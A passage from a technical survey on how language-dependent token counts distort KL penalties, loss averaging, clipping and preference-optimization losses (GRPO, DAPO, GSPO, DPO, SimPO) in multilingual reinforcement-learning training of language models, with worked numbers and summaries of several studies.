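Reinforcement learning probably involves a mixture of the two. Suppose the important choices account for 11 nats in both languages, and background drift adds 0.01 nats per token. The sums are then 12 nats in English and 14 in the translation, so a summed penalty is 17 per cent too high for the translation. The averages are 0.12 and 0.047 nats per token, so an averaged penalty is 61 per cent too low. At a premium of 3, the sum remains less distorted than the average until background drift makes up about 37 per cent of the English total. The Alibaba results suggest that the share is smaller, but not conclusively, because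 very small divergences at many positions can still add up.

### Subtracting the penalty from the reward or adding it to the loss

Write $r_t$ for the reference's probability of a sampled token divided by the policy's. The two common estimators of the divergence are

$$\mathrm{k1}_t = -\log r_t, \qquad \mathrm{k3}_t = r_t - 1 - \log r_t.$$

The estimators k1 and k3 both average out to the true KL divergence. The simple log-ratio k1 can be negative on a particular sample, but k3 is never negative and usually varies less.

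The k1 and k3 estimators respond differently when a word is split into more tokens. For the word whose probability doubles, k1 gives 0.69 however the tokenizer splits it, because the log of a product is the sum of the logs. k3 gives 0.19 if the word is one token, but a total of 0.11 if it is two tokens that share the increase equally. The averages over many samples still agree, so the split affects the noise in the estimate but not its expected value.

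Amini and colleagues reduce the noise by computing the exact divergence over the whole vocabulary at each step, instead of using only the sampled token. This works slightly less well with finer tokens, because each calculation covers less of a word and so averages out less of the variation.

The PPO recipe subtracts the penalty from the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the reward model's score usually arrives at the last token, while the penalty is spread over all the tokens. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) treats each token's divergence as a small negative reward and shows that these add up, on average, to the divergence over the complete response. The penalty is therefore a sum, so the analysis of sums above applies directly.

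GRPO puts the penalty in the loss, as a separate term that the software differentiates along with the rest. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, worked out what each combination does and tested them by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems:

| Estimator | Position | Gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | Reward | Correct on average | Stable |
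| k1 | Loss | Zero on average | Unstable |
| k3 | Reward | Biased | Collapsed |
| k3 | Loss (GRPO) | Biased | Stable |

Putting k1 in the loss adds noise but does not, on average, penalize the model for moving away from the reference model. Token counts therefore cannot make this penalty too strong or too weak for a language.

Tang and Munos show that k3, which is biased when used in the loss, pulls the policy towards the reference through the divergence in the opposite direction, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, one token at a time. This loss leaves out the effect of each token on the ones that follow. Nothing is lost inside a word that is a single token, but if the word is split into three, the loss leaves out how the choice of the first token changes the divergence at the second and third. The invariance that the chain rule guarantees for the total therefore holds only approximately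 for GRPO's gradient, unless the policy and the reference agree on how the word continues.

GRPO also divides by length. In its original form, the update for a response of $T$ tokens with advantage $A$ is, before clipping takes effect,

$$\frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big( A\, \nabla \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \beta\, \nabla\, \mathrm{k3}_t \Big).$$

The factor $1/T$ multiplies both the reward term and the KL penalty, so going from 100 tokens to 300 shrinks both to a third and leaves the balance between them at $\beta$. The whole update is smaller for the longer text, but that concerns the policy loss. Although GRPO averages its penalty, the averaged penalty in the table above, which is a third as large for the translation, does not describe GRPO.

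The discount appears when the software averages the KL term alone:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} A\, \nabla \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \;-\; \frac{\beta}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla\, \mathrm{k3}_t.$$

Now the summed KL has a coefficient of $\beta/T$, while the reward keeps its full weight. Two training programs can therefore both report a "mean KL" with the same $\beta$ and still treat a high-premium language quite differently. One can tell them apart only by checking the divisor on the reward term.

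### One coefficient for every language

Developers usually set one $\beta$ for all languages. Some let the software adjust it during training to keep the measured divergence near a target. In a mixed batch, the divergence in one language then affects the penalty on the others. Suppose a batch has 90 English responses of 100 tokens each and 10 equivalent responses in a language with a premium of 3, and every token adds 0.04 nats of divergence. The divergence is 4 nats for each English response and 12 for each of the others, for an average of 4.8. The 10 responses in the second language account for 25 per cent of the total. If the target is 4 nats, the software raises $\beta$ for the whole batch, including the English responses that were already on target.

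When KL is averaged over tokens and both languages shift by the same total amount, the error is in the opposite direction. The measured KL is 0.12 for English and 0.04 for the second language, so the batch average is 0.112. A controller with a target of 0.12 then lowers $\beta$, which weakens the penalty on the second language even though it was already the less restrained of the two.

Using the same $\beta$ for every language also assumes that a point of reward means the same thing in each. If the reward model's scores for good and bad answers are half as far apart in Khmer as in English, the penalty is twice as strong relative to that gap in Khmer, regardless of the tokenizer. A developer could offset either problem with a separate $\beta$ for each language, but only if they knew the size of both. Recipes that leave out the KL term, as DAPO does, avoid both problems.

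### Three multilingual studies

*Distill Where the Student Goes* comes closest to addressing the choice between sums and averages. It trains small models to answer questions in Indonesian, Korean, Thai and Vietnamese using English documents. Its KL term keeps the small model close to a larger teacher, whereas ordinary alignment training would keep it close to its own earlier version. The objective as written averages this term over the tokens of the response but does not average the reward term. The main experiments all use the same coefficient, 0.02.

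The stated reason is a lemma that the summed divergence of a response equals its length times the average per token. The argument is that, with a fixed $\beta$, a summed penalty has an effective strength of $\beta$ times the length, and averaging removes this dependence. The lemma is an identity, so it holds in every row of the 12-nat table. But the conclusion also assumes that the average stays the same as responses get longer, meaning that drift per token is equal. If the total shift is equal instead, the averaged penalty is the one that depends on length.

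The KL term was useful. On one multi-hop question set, a model trained on the reward alone answered Indonesian questions in Indonesian 28 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent when the KL term was included. On a biomedical set, the term improved overlap with the reference answers most in Thai, by 8.9 points, and least in Vietnamese, by 4.1. The gain in Thai suggests that the penalty was not too weak there, but it does not measure how strongly the penalty restrained the model, because the teacher also passes on knowledge of the language that the small model lacks.

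The sweep over coefficients is more informative. On the multi-hop set, scores for staying in the right language and for overlap with the reference answer held steady between 0.002 and 0.02, and performance got worse at 0.2. If a tenfold change in the coefficient makes little difference to these measures, a threefold distortion from token counts may not either, at least for a developer who starts in the middle of that range. However, a third measure, the score from a judging model, fell steadily as the coefficient grew.

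Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching*, trained Qwen3 models to reason in French, Portuguese, Japanese, Korean and Thai. They started from models that reasoned in a mixture of English and the target language, then used GRPO while raising the threshold for the share of reasoning steps in the target language from 10 to 95 per cent. Applying a KL penalty from the start slowed the switch. The reference model gives English a higher probability, so every move away from English increases the divergence, regardless of token counts.

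To address this, Wang and colleagues replaced the reference with the current policy whenever the KL loss exceeded 0.2, and applied a penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 from then on. If the 0.2 is an average per token, as is usual with GRPO, a 100-token answer reaches it at a total of 20 nats and a 300-token answer at 60. They report that performance drops substantially without these measures. But the ablation removes the reset and the penalty together, so we can't tell from it how much each contributes. It also doesn't compare a summed penalty with an averaged one.

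In the third study, *Why Summaries Turn Neutral*, Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues (2026) trained models to summarize texts in eight languages and measured how much the sentiment of the summaries varied. Low variance means that the summaries have become uniformly neutral. The paper reports that the loss of variance was most pronounced in Finnish and Hungarian, and attributes this to the rich word forms of those languages. Tokenizers tend to split such words into many tokens, so the result may at first seem to show that a summed KL penalty is too strong for high-premium languages.

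The study's figures do not support this. After training, variance was 0.121 in English, 0.163 in Finnish, 0.175 in Hungarian and 0.187 in Arabic, so English summaries were the most neutral by the study's measure. Variance could still have fallen more in Finnish than in English if it had started much higher, but the study does not report starting values by language. It gives only one, 0.210, for the model before reinforcement learning. If that is the English value, variance fell by 42 per cent in English, and it would have had to start above 0.28 in Finnish and above 0.30 in Hungarian to have fallen by a larger share.

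Krasitskii and colleagues also report that the variance falls as $\beta$ rises, from 0.184 at $\beta = 0.05$ to 0.121 at 0.10 and 0.073 at 0.20. This is odd, because a stronger KL penalty should keep the policy closer to the model it started from, and so keep the variance closer to 0.210. They also state that the KL penalty accounts for about 82 per cent of the negative attribution on emotional words, meaning the pressure against using them, but this figure is the negative part of the KL term's own effect, not its share of the total pressure. In their table, the positive and negative shares add up to 100 per cent for each component separately, with negative shares of 58 per cent for the reward model and 75 per cent for clipping. The study did not count tokens in any of the eight languages.

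## Averaging and clipping in the policy loss

The KL penalty is optional, and DAPO omits it, but every method that trains on sampled responses needs a policy loss, which makes well-scored responses more likely and badly scored ones less likely. Training software computes this loss for each token and then combines the losses across a batch into a single number. Methods differ in what they divide by when combining them, and at a premium of 3 this choice can change a language's weight in the update threefold.

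### One reward and many tokens

The goal is a higher expected reward, so training should follow the gradient of that quantity, the direction in which it rises fastest. Shen and colleagues derive it as

$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}\left[ r(x,y) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \right].$$

The sum on the right is the gradient of $\log \pi(y \mid x)$, so the formula weights the log-probability of the whole response by the reward, without dividing by length. Using the advantage instead of the reward makes the estimate less noisy without changing its average.

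Suppose a GRPO group has $G$ responses, and response $i$ has $T_i$ tokens and an advantage $A_i$. Write $w_{i,t}$ for the ratio of a token's current probability to its probability at sampling. The token then contributes

$$\phi_{i,t} = \min\big( w_{i,t} A_i,\; \mathrm{clip}(w_{i,t},\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i \big),$$

where the clip function replaces any ratio outside the two limits with the nearer limit. GRPO and its two best-known revisions all maximize

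$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{G} \frac{1}{D_i} \sum_{t=1}^{T_i} \phi_{i,t}\right],$$

and differ here only in the divisor $D_i$:

| Method | Divisor $D_i$ |
|---|---|
| GRPO | $G \times T_i$ |
| DAPO | $T_1 + T_2 + \dots + T_G$ |
| Dr. GRPO | $G \times M$, with $M$ constant |

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO, which uses a sequence-mean loss: it averages over the tokens of each response, then over the responses. The formula above omits GRPO's KL term. *DAPO* (2025) uses a token-mean loss, which averages over all the tokens in the group together. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right", in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. Its $M$ can be any fixed number, such as the maximum response length in tokens.

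The methods also differ outside this formula. GRPO and DAPO divide each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, but Dr. GRPO does not. DAPO also raises the upper clipping limit and discards prompts whose responses are all correct or all incorrect.

### The bias that the revisions were meant to remove

Suppose two correct answers to the same prompt have 100 and 400 tokens. Under GRPO, each token in the short answer has four times the weight of a token in the long one. Liu and colleagues point out that this favours shorter answers among the correct ones. It also favours longer answers among the wrong ones, because each token in a long wrong answer gets a weaker downward push.

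They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics problems with both GRPO and Dr. GRPO. With GRPO, responses kept getting longer even after the reward began to rise more slowly. Dr. GRPO limited this growth, and wrong answers on the test problems became substantially shorter. They also found GRPO's division by response length in all five open-source PPO implementations they examined, although PPO's formula, as they state it, has no such divisor. They suspect that the division is a habit carried over from pretraining, where it is harmless because every block of text has the same length.

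*DAPO* describes a related problem, that tokens in long solutions count for too little. As a result, the model learns slowly from long, good solutions, and the loss is too weak to suppress gibberish and repetition in long, bad ones. Switching to the token-mean raised accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition only from 41 to 42 per cent, and the paper puts more emphasis on steadier training.

Both arguments compare long and short responses to one prompt. A token premium instead lengthens all the responses in a language, whether right or wrong. At $P = 3$, the answers of 100 and 400 tokens become 300 and 1,200, and their relative weights stay at four to one. But the premium can change the weight of the whole language relative to English.

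### An English answer and its translation in one batch

Suppose a batch contains a 200-token English answer and an equivalent 600-token answer in a language with $P = 3$. Each answers a prompt in its own language, and both have the same advantage. Before the first update, all the ratios are 1, so the push on each answer's log-probability is the advantage divided by $D_i$. The table leaves out factors that are the same for both answers, such as the number of responses.

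| Averaging rule | English, 200 tokens | Translation, 600 tokens | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence-mean (GRPO) | 1/200 | 1/600 | 3 : 1 |
| Token-mean over the batch | 1/800 | 1/800 | 1 : 1 |
| Token-mean within each prompt's group | 1/200 | 1/600 | 3 : 1 |
| Constant divisor of 1,000 (Dr. GRPO) | 1/1,000 | 1/1,000 | 1 : 1 |

Only the ratio within a row matters, since a developer can make up for a smaller overall scale with a higher learning rate.

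The third row is DAPO's formula as published. Responses to a prompt are usually all in the prompt's language, so the group's token total is three times as large for the translated prompt. Pooling tokens within the group evens out length differences between responses to one prompt, but it leaves the difference between languages the same as in GRPO. Removing that difference requires a pool that contains both languages.

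"Token-mean" can therefore refer to two losses that treat languages quite differently. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota, 2026) describes DAPO's divisor as the group's total token count. *Gazal-R1* (Adly, Samy and Fawzy, 2025), a report on a medical model, gives the same formula but adds that the software used normalizes over the local batch only, so the loss varies slightly with the local batch size. In a multilingual run, the variation could be large. If the two answers above fall in the same local batch, each token gets a weight of 1/800. If they fall in separate batches and the software averages the results, the weights return to 1/200 and 1/600. The way the developer divides the work among processors would then affect how strongly each language is trained.

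### Weight per token and weight per answer

The sequence-mean weights each of the English answer's 200 tokens by 1/200 and each of the translation's 600 tokens by 1/600, so the weights add up to 1 for each response. *Balanced Aggregation* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) correctly describes the rule as giving every response equal weight in this sense. However, the coefficient on the translation's log-probability is a third of the coefficient on the English answer's.

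The difference matters because tokens do not add equally to the gradient. If they did, 600 tokens at a third of the weight would have the same effect as 200 at full weight. A token that the model already expects adds very little. For a sampled token with probability $p$, the gradient on its raw score, the number from which the model computes the probability, is proportional to $1 - p$. The word from the earlier examples, with probability 0.1 as a single token, contributes 0.9. Split into three tokens with probabilities 0.2, 0.625 and 0.8, it contributes 0.8, 0.375 and 0.2. The total is 1.375, about one and a half times as much, even though there are three times as many tokens. Dividing by the number of tokens reduces this to about half of the English value.

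This is only a rough guide, since the three pulls act on different predictions. But Liu and colleagues conclude from their derivation that an objective for maximizing expected reward should not include length. If all responses in a language are three times as long as English ones, the sequence-mean has the same effect as giving each prompt in that language a third of the weight of an English prompt.

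The distortion arises only when a model trains on a mixture of languages. AdamW, the usual optimizer, rescales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients, so a factor that stays constant throughout a run largely cancels out. A model trained only on Telugu would learn about as fast if its loss were divided by 600 instead of 200. In a mixed run, AdamW rescales the combined gradient, so it cannot restore the share that one language loses to a larger divisor.

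### What Balanced Aggregation found

Huang and colleagues find fault with both averages. Under the token-mean, they show, the balance between responses with positive and negative advantages depends on the average length of each kind. If wrong answers are longer, the update consists mostly of pushing wrong answers down. The sequence-mean avoids this but gives less weight to each token of a long response. Their alternative, Balanced Aggregation, averages over tokens separately within the two sets and then weights each set by its number of responses:

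$$\frac{k}{G} \cdot \frac{1}{N_+} \sum_{i:\, A_i > 0} \sum_{t} \phi_{i,t} \;+\; \frac{G-k}{G} \cdot \frac{1}{N_-} \sum_{i:\, A_i < 0} \sum_{t} \phi_{i,t}.$$

Here $k$ of the $G$ responses have a positive advantage, and $N_+$ and $N_-$ are the token totals of the two sets.

They trained two models on two sets of mathematics problems for 500 steps, with 16 responses per prompt, and changed only the averaging rule between runs. The table shows the average percentage accuracy over six benchmarks, first at its peak and then at the last step.

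| Training set and model | Sequence-mean | Token-mean | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO-17k, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 35.8, 34.5 | 36.0, 33.6 | 36.3, 34.2 |
| DAPO-17k, Qwen3-1.7B | 49.5, 44.8 | 48.8, 43.6 | 49.3, 47.0 |
| Polaris, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 34.1, 31.7 | 35.4, 32.9 | 34.2, 33.2 |
| Polaris, Qwen3-1.7B | 48.1, 46.1 | 48.4, 43.5 | 48.8, 46.4 |

The token-mean lost the most between peak and last step in all four settings, and Balanced Aggregation finished highest in three. Huang and colleagues conclude that the token-mean suits Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the sequence-mean suits Qwen3-1.7B. They attribute this to response length, which varies more overall in the first model and differs more between right and wrong answers in the second. The pattern holds in three of the four settings, whether measured at the peak or the last step, and most of the differences at the peak are below one point.

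The gradient of expected reward also sums over all the tokens of a response, so by that standard the length dependence they criticize is not an error. Their evidence against it is that, in training runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the token-mean loss drifted well above zero while the other two losses stayed close to zero.

Balanced Aggregation does not help with the 200-token and 600-token answers. If every response in a group has length $T$, its formula gives each answer a weight of $1/(G \times T)$, the same as GRPO's. A premium also does not change the balance between right and wrong answers within one language, because it lengthens both by the same factor.

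Groups with mixed languages are different. Suppose a model gives eight correct answers in English at 200 tokens each, and eight wrong ones in the language of the prompt at 600. Under the token-mean, the wrong answers hold three quarters of all the token weight, and every one of them is in the user's language. Balanced Aggregation would give each side half. (Calibrating the rewards in such groups is a separate remedy.)

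### How much change clipping permits

With $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and a positive advantage, a token stops contributing to the update once its probability has risen by 20 per cent since sampling, which is a gain of $\ln 1.2$, or 0.182 nats. A 200-token answer can gain about 36 nats by the time every token reaches this limit, and its 600-token translation can gain about 109. The lower limit is a ratio of 0.8, which allows losses of about 45 and 134 nats. The limit on the total change is therefore three times looser for the translation.

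In practice, answers stay far below these ceilings. A token with probability 0.9 can rise by at most 11 per cent, so the upper limit never stops it. *DAPO* gives the example of a token with probability 0.01, which the limit holds to 0.012, and reports that tokens that hit the upper limit had an average probability below 0.2. Clipping mainly restrains unlikely tokens, which is why *DAPO* raises the upper limit to 1.28.

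The number of tokens still matters if an unlikely word has several uncertain pieces. As a single token, a word with probability 0.1 can rise to 0.12 or fall to 0.08 before clipping stops it. Split into the same three tokens as before, it can rise to 0.24 × 0.75 × 0.96, or 0.173, and fall to 0.051. If the later pieces were already certain, the first would have a probability of 0.1 and the word could again rise only to 0.12. The wider range therefore comes from uncertainty about how a word continues, which is probably greater in languages the model knows poorly.

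How often this happens depends on how many updates the software makes before it samples new responses. At the first update, every ratio is 1, so none reaches a clipping limit. *DeepSeekMath* made one update per round, and Nohara and colleagues chose settings that keep the policy identical to the one that generated the responses. *DAPO* made 16 updates per round, so the later ones used ratios that had already moved away from 1.

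### GSPO's ratio for the whole response

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, argue that clipping single tokens is a mistake when the reward belongs to the whole response. Their method, GSPO, which Alibaba used for its Qwen3 models, computes one ratio per response and clips that:

$$s_i = \left( \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_i \mid x)} \right)^{1/T_i}, \qquad \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G} \sum_{i=1}^{G} \min\big( s_i A_i,\; \mathrm{clip}(s_i,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i \big)\right],$$

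where $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the policy that wrote the responses. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) calls the ratio inside the brackets theoretically well founded, because it measures how far the sampled response departs from the current policy. That ratio does not change if a tokenizer cuts the same text more finely and the text keeps its probability. The exponent $1/T_i$ brings the token count back in.

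Zheng and colleagues added the exponent because, without it, a few tokens could make the ratio swing dramatically, and responses of different lengths would need different clipping limits. *Failure Makes the Agent Stronger* (2025) proves that if every token's log-ratio lies between $-L$ and $L$, the normalized ratio lies between $e^{-L}$ and $e^{L}$ at any response length $T$, while the plain ratio can range from $e^{-LT}$ to $e^{LT}$. However, *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that the normalized ratio no longer corrects exactly for the difference between the two policies.

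Under the same test as before, a limit of 1.2 on $s_i$ allows a total change of $T_i \ln 1.2$, which is again 36 nats over 200 tokens and 109 over 600. But GSPO clips the entire answer once the average token reaches the limit, even if most of the change comes from a few tokens. Zheng and colleagues also used far tighter limits in their GSPO experiments, allowing 0.0004 above 1 and 0.0003 below, compared with 0.27 and 0.2 for GRPO. Their upper limit for GSPO allows a total of 0.08 nats over 200 tokens and 0.24 over 600.

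Suppose an update raises the log-probability of both answers by 0.12 nats. The average increase is 0.0006 nats per token in English, which is over the limit, and 0.0002 in the translation, which is under it. GSPO then drops the English answer from further updates in that round but keeps training on the translation. GSPO would have treated the answers alike if both had moved by the same amount per token, and the designers' argument that one limit suits all lengths holds only in that case.

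This difference could matter more for GSPO than for GRPO, because GSPO clipped about a hundred times as large a fraction of the tokens in those experiments, though it still trained more efficiently. GSPO's gradient also keeps the factor of $1/T_i$, so the two answers start with weights of 1/200 and 1/600. The translation therefore gets a smaller weight but contributes to the gradient for more of the round, and there is no reason to expect these two effects to cancel.

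### Training in eleven languages without a KL penalty

The most extensive experiment on real languages is by Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026), in *GRPO Beyond English*. They used nine models of up to 8 billion parameters from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and SmolLM3 families. They trained each model in separate runs for English, Chinese, German, French, Spanish, Russian, Japanese, Thai, Swahili, Telugu and Bengali, plus one run on all eleven together. The loss followed DAPO, with no KL penalty, and omitted division by the standard deviation, as in Dr. GRPO.

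The problems came from a generator that produces logic, arithmetic and puzzle tasks in 14 languages and raises the difficulty as the model improves. Training used 62 of its 92 tasks, and the other 30 were only for testing. Each run had 500 steps of 64 prompts, with eight responses per prompt. A correct answer earned a reward and up to two bonuses, each half the size of the reward, one for format and one for the language of the reasoning. The language bonus was for reasoning in English in some runs and in the language of the prompt in others.

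Much of what a model learned in one language carried over to the others. With the English bonus, training in a language raised scores in that language on new examples of the trained tasks by 25.6 points in French and up to 32.2 in Swahili, averaged over the nine models. Training only in Spanish raised French scores by just one point less than training in French did. Swahili depended far more on its own data, since training in Telugu, the next best choice, raised Swahili scores by only 20.5 points. On tasks that no model had trained on, the gains were about 5 to 11 points.

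The run on all eleven languages is the one in which a length divisor could shift weight between languages:

| Test language | Trained on that language only | Trained on all eleven | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | +25.9 | +23.8 | 2.1 |
| French | +25.6 | +23.2 | 2.4 |
| Thai | +28.6 | +24.4 | 4.2 |
| Bengali | +30.7 | +24.0 | 6.7 |
| Telugu | +31.2 | +22.6 | 8.6 |
| Swahili | +32.2 | +20.7 | 11.5 |

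A simpler explanation for this result than the distortion in the 200-token and 600-token batch is that each language supplied only an eleventh of the prompts in the joint run, and Swahili gained least from the other ten languages. These runs rewarded English reasoning, and after training in a single language with this bonus, about nine in ten responses to prompts in that language reasoned in English. The responses were therefore mostly English text whatever the language of the prompt, and prompt tokens do not enter the loss. The largest difference is also in Swahili, which uses Latin letters.

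When the bonus instead rewarded using the prompt's language, about 95 per cent of responses to prompts in the training language used that language. Accuracy was 1.3 to 4.1 points lower on average than with English reasoning, depending on the model, and dropped most in Bengali, Telugu and Swahili. Most of these comparisons come from runs in a single language, where AdamW largely cancels the divisor's effect.

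Training the already post-trained Qwen3 models on Swahili or Telugu caused extreme performance drops in other languages on tasks with English content, such as word puzzles, while performance in the training language held up. On hard mathematics problems, the same model family lost an average of 12 to 16 points in the training language and 14 to 21 in the others, although scores on easy problems rose slightly. Training on English prompts mostly prevented the drops on hard problems.

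Reinforcement learning can therefore produce uneven results across languages even without a KL penalty. Dobler and colleagues suggest that a penalty might have reduced the damage but also held back some of the gains. They used one random seed and one training recipe throughout. Their tasks had checkable answers, so the results do not directly concern refusals or other safety behaviour.

These experiments also did not vary fertility, and the pattern of damage does not follow token counts. Bengali's token premium is about 4.5 on the closely related Qwen2.5 tokenizer, yet Bengali training did not cause the losses on English-content tasks that Swahili training did. With the bonus for reasoning in the prompt's language, Swahili training harmed the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on easy mathematics but not the 4-billion-parameter model, while Bengali training harmed only the larger model. Both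 models use the same tokenizer, so differences in token premium cannot explain this reversal.

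## Length normalization in training on preference pairs

The two answers in a preference pair are normally both in the language of the prompt, so a token premium lengthens them by the same factor. The premium does not affect the comparison between them in DPO, as long as their probabilities stay the same, but it does in SimPO.

### The two losses

Write $y_w$ for the preferred answer, $y_l$ for the rejected one, and $\sigma$ for the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss in *Direct Preference Optimization* is, for one pair,

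$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \right).$$

The number in the large brackets is the margin $m$. Training pushes the preferred answer's log-probability up and the rejected one's down, each with strength $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$, so a pair the model already ranks correctly gets a weaker push.

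As with the KL penalty, splitting the same string into more tokens leaves each log-ratio unchanged if both models keep their probabilities for the string. Suppose the policy gives the preferred and rejected answers log-probabilities of −90 and −110, the reference gives them −95 and −105, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The margin is then 0.1 × (5 + 5), or 1, and the push is 0.027, whether the answers take 100 tokens or 300. At the first update, the policy and the reference assign the same probabilities, so the margin is zero and the push is $\beta/2$ for every pair in every language.

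*SteadyThought* (2026) describes DPO as sensitive to response length because its log-ratios sum contributions from each token. This is true when one answer is longer because it contains more text, since the extra sentences add their own log-ratios. But splitting the same text into more tokens does not necessarily make its log-ratio larger.

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, use average log-probabilities instead of log-ratios:

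$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\left( \frac{\beta}{T_w} \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{T_l} \log \pi(y_l \mid x) - \gamma \right),$$

where $T_w$ and $T_l$ are the token counts of the two answers. The target margin $\gamma$ is the amount by which the preferred answer's score should exceed the other's. The push on the preferred answer's log-probability is $\beta\,\sigma(\gamma - m)/T_w$, where $m$ is now the difference between the two scores.

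### The same pair at 100 and 300 tokens

This example uses $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, typical settings for SimPO, and the same log-probabilities of −90 and −110. In English, where each answer has 100 tokens, the averages are −0.9 and −1.1 and the margin is 0.40. In a language with a premium of 3, the averages are −0.30 and −0.37 and the margin is 0.13. The last column of the table shows the result if the translation instead has the same average log-probability per token as the English.

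| | English, 100 tokens | Translation, equal totals | Translation, equal averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities | −90, −110 | −90, −110 | −270, −330 |
| SimPO margin | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.40 |
| Push on preferred answer | 0.0105 | 0.0039 | 0.0035 |

With equal totals, the push falls to 37 per cent of its English value. It stays above a third because the smaller margin raises the pair's weight from 0.52 to 0.59.

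When the averages are equal, the push is exactly a third as large, but the 300 uncertain tokens also produce a larger gradient, which roughly offsets the division by length. Averaging is therefore fair to the translation under this assumption but not under the first. Real languages probably fall between the two.

The premium does not cancel because SimPO takes the difference between the two averages, and a common divisor shrinks a difference. If both answers become $P$ times as long and keep their probabilities, the loss becomes

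$$-\log \sigma\left( \frac{1}{P}\left[ \frac{\beta}{T_w} \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{T_l} \log \pi(y_l \mid x) \right] - \gamma \right),$$

with $T_w$ and $T_l$ still the English counts. This is the English loss with $\beta/P$ in place of $\beta$ and the target margin left as it was. At a premium of 3, a developer who sets $\beta$ to 2 trains the other language at 0.67. Meng and colleagues searched only between 2.0 and 2.5.

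The same target margin also requires a larger log-probability gap for the translation. To reach a margin of 0.5, the preferred English answer has to be 25 nats more probable than the rejected one, while its translation has to be 75 nats more probable. SimPO pushes the translation less hard even though it has further to go. This can reverse in a long enough run. Once the gap between the preferred and rejected answers passes about 114 nats in both languages, the English pair's weight has dropped so far that the translation gets the larger push.

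### Why developers normalize anyway

Meng and colleagues had good reasons to divide by length in SimPO. Longer answers tend to have lower total log-probabilities, so a loss that compares totals has to inflate the probability of long answers whenever the preferred answer is the longer one. When they removed the division, the model produced long, repetitive text. On AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 Turbo judges answers to 805 questions, the length-controlled win rate fell from 21.5 to 11.9 per cent for one Mistral model and from 32.1 to 19.1 per cent for another. DPO, which doesn't divide by length, scored 15.1 and 26.8 per cent.

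"SimPO: Simple Preference Optimization with a Reference-Free Reward" suggests that DPO's reference model also partly corrects for length. A long answer has a low probability under both the trained model and the reference model, and taking the ratio of the two cancels much of this effect. In the paper's measurements, the rank correlation between an answer's length and its average log-probability was 0.82 for SimPO without normalization, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO. A multilingual developer who wants to avoid SimPO's division by token count therefore has reason to keep the reference model.

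Some developers use both. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) compares preference datasets by training eight models with a length-normalized form of DPO, following the Tülu 3 recipe. It describes the DPO objective as "inherently length-normalized", but the published loss is a sum, and the division by length comes from a software setting. With $\beta$ at 5, as it is for seven of the models, the push at the first update is 0.025 for a 100-token answer and 0.008 for a 300-token one. The lower effective $\beta$ also loosens the tie to the reference, so the translation starts with a weaker push but can eventually move further.

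The same setting appears in a model built for many languages. *Apertus* (2025) reports using QRPO, a related method that learns from reward scores, with a coefficient of 5 divided by response length. The coefficient averaged about 0.03, which corresponds to a response of about 170 tokens. In a language with a token premium of 3, the same response would have a coefficient of 0.01. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports using DPO for this stage, which a token premium affects only if the software averages the log-ratios.

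### Preference training in 23 languages

Early work on multilingual preference training dealt with more basic problems than token counts. Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues (2024) asked in *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages* whether earlier attempts had failed because of the methods or because of poor data. They trained Aya 23 8B, a model covering 23 languages, with DPO and with RLOO, a reinforcement learning method that compares each sampled response with the others for the same prompt.

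The preference pairs were built from about 50,000 English prompts translated into the other 22 languages. One model answered in English and a translation system translated the answer, while a second, more multilingual model answered directly in the target language. The reward model ranked the translated answer lower 91 per cent of the time, so training on these pairs largely taught the model to avoid signs of machine translation.

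With 50,000 examples spread over all 23 languages, the DPO model won 47.0 per cent of comparisons with the original Aya and lost 37.1, while the RLOO model won 54.0 and lost 38.0. RLOO's lead in win rate was larger on languages absent from training. After training on five languages, DPO won 43.3 per cent of comparisons on the other 18 and RLOO won 54.9. Replacing English-only data with the same amount of data from all 23 languages lowered DPO's English win rate from 52.0 to 44.5 per cent but raised RLOO's from 47.5 to 53.0.

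Dang and colleagues read this as evidence that DPO is more affected by interference between languages and that sampling fresh responses helps. Tokenization is unlikely to explain the difference, because both methods, as published, use the log-probability of the whole response without dividing it by length as SimPO does.

### CAPO's argument from token rates

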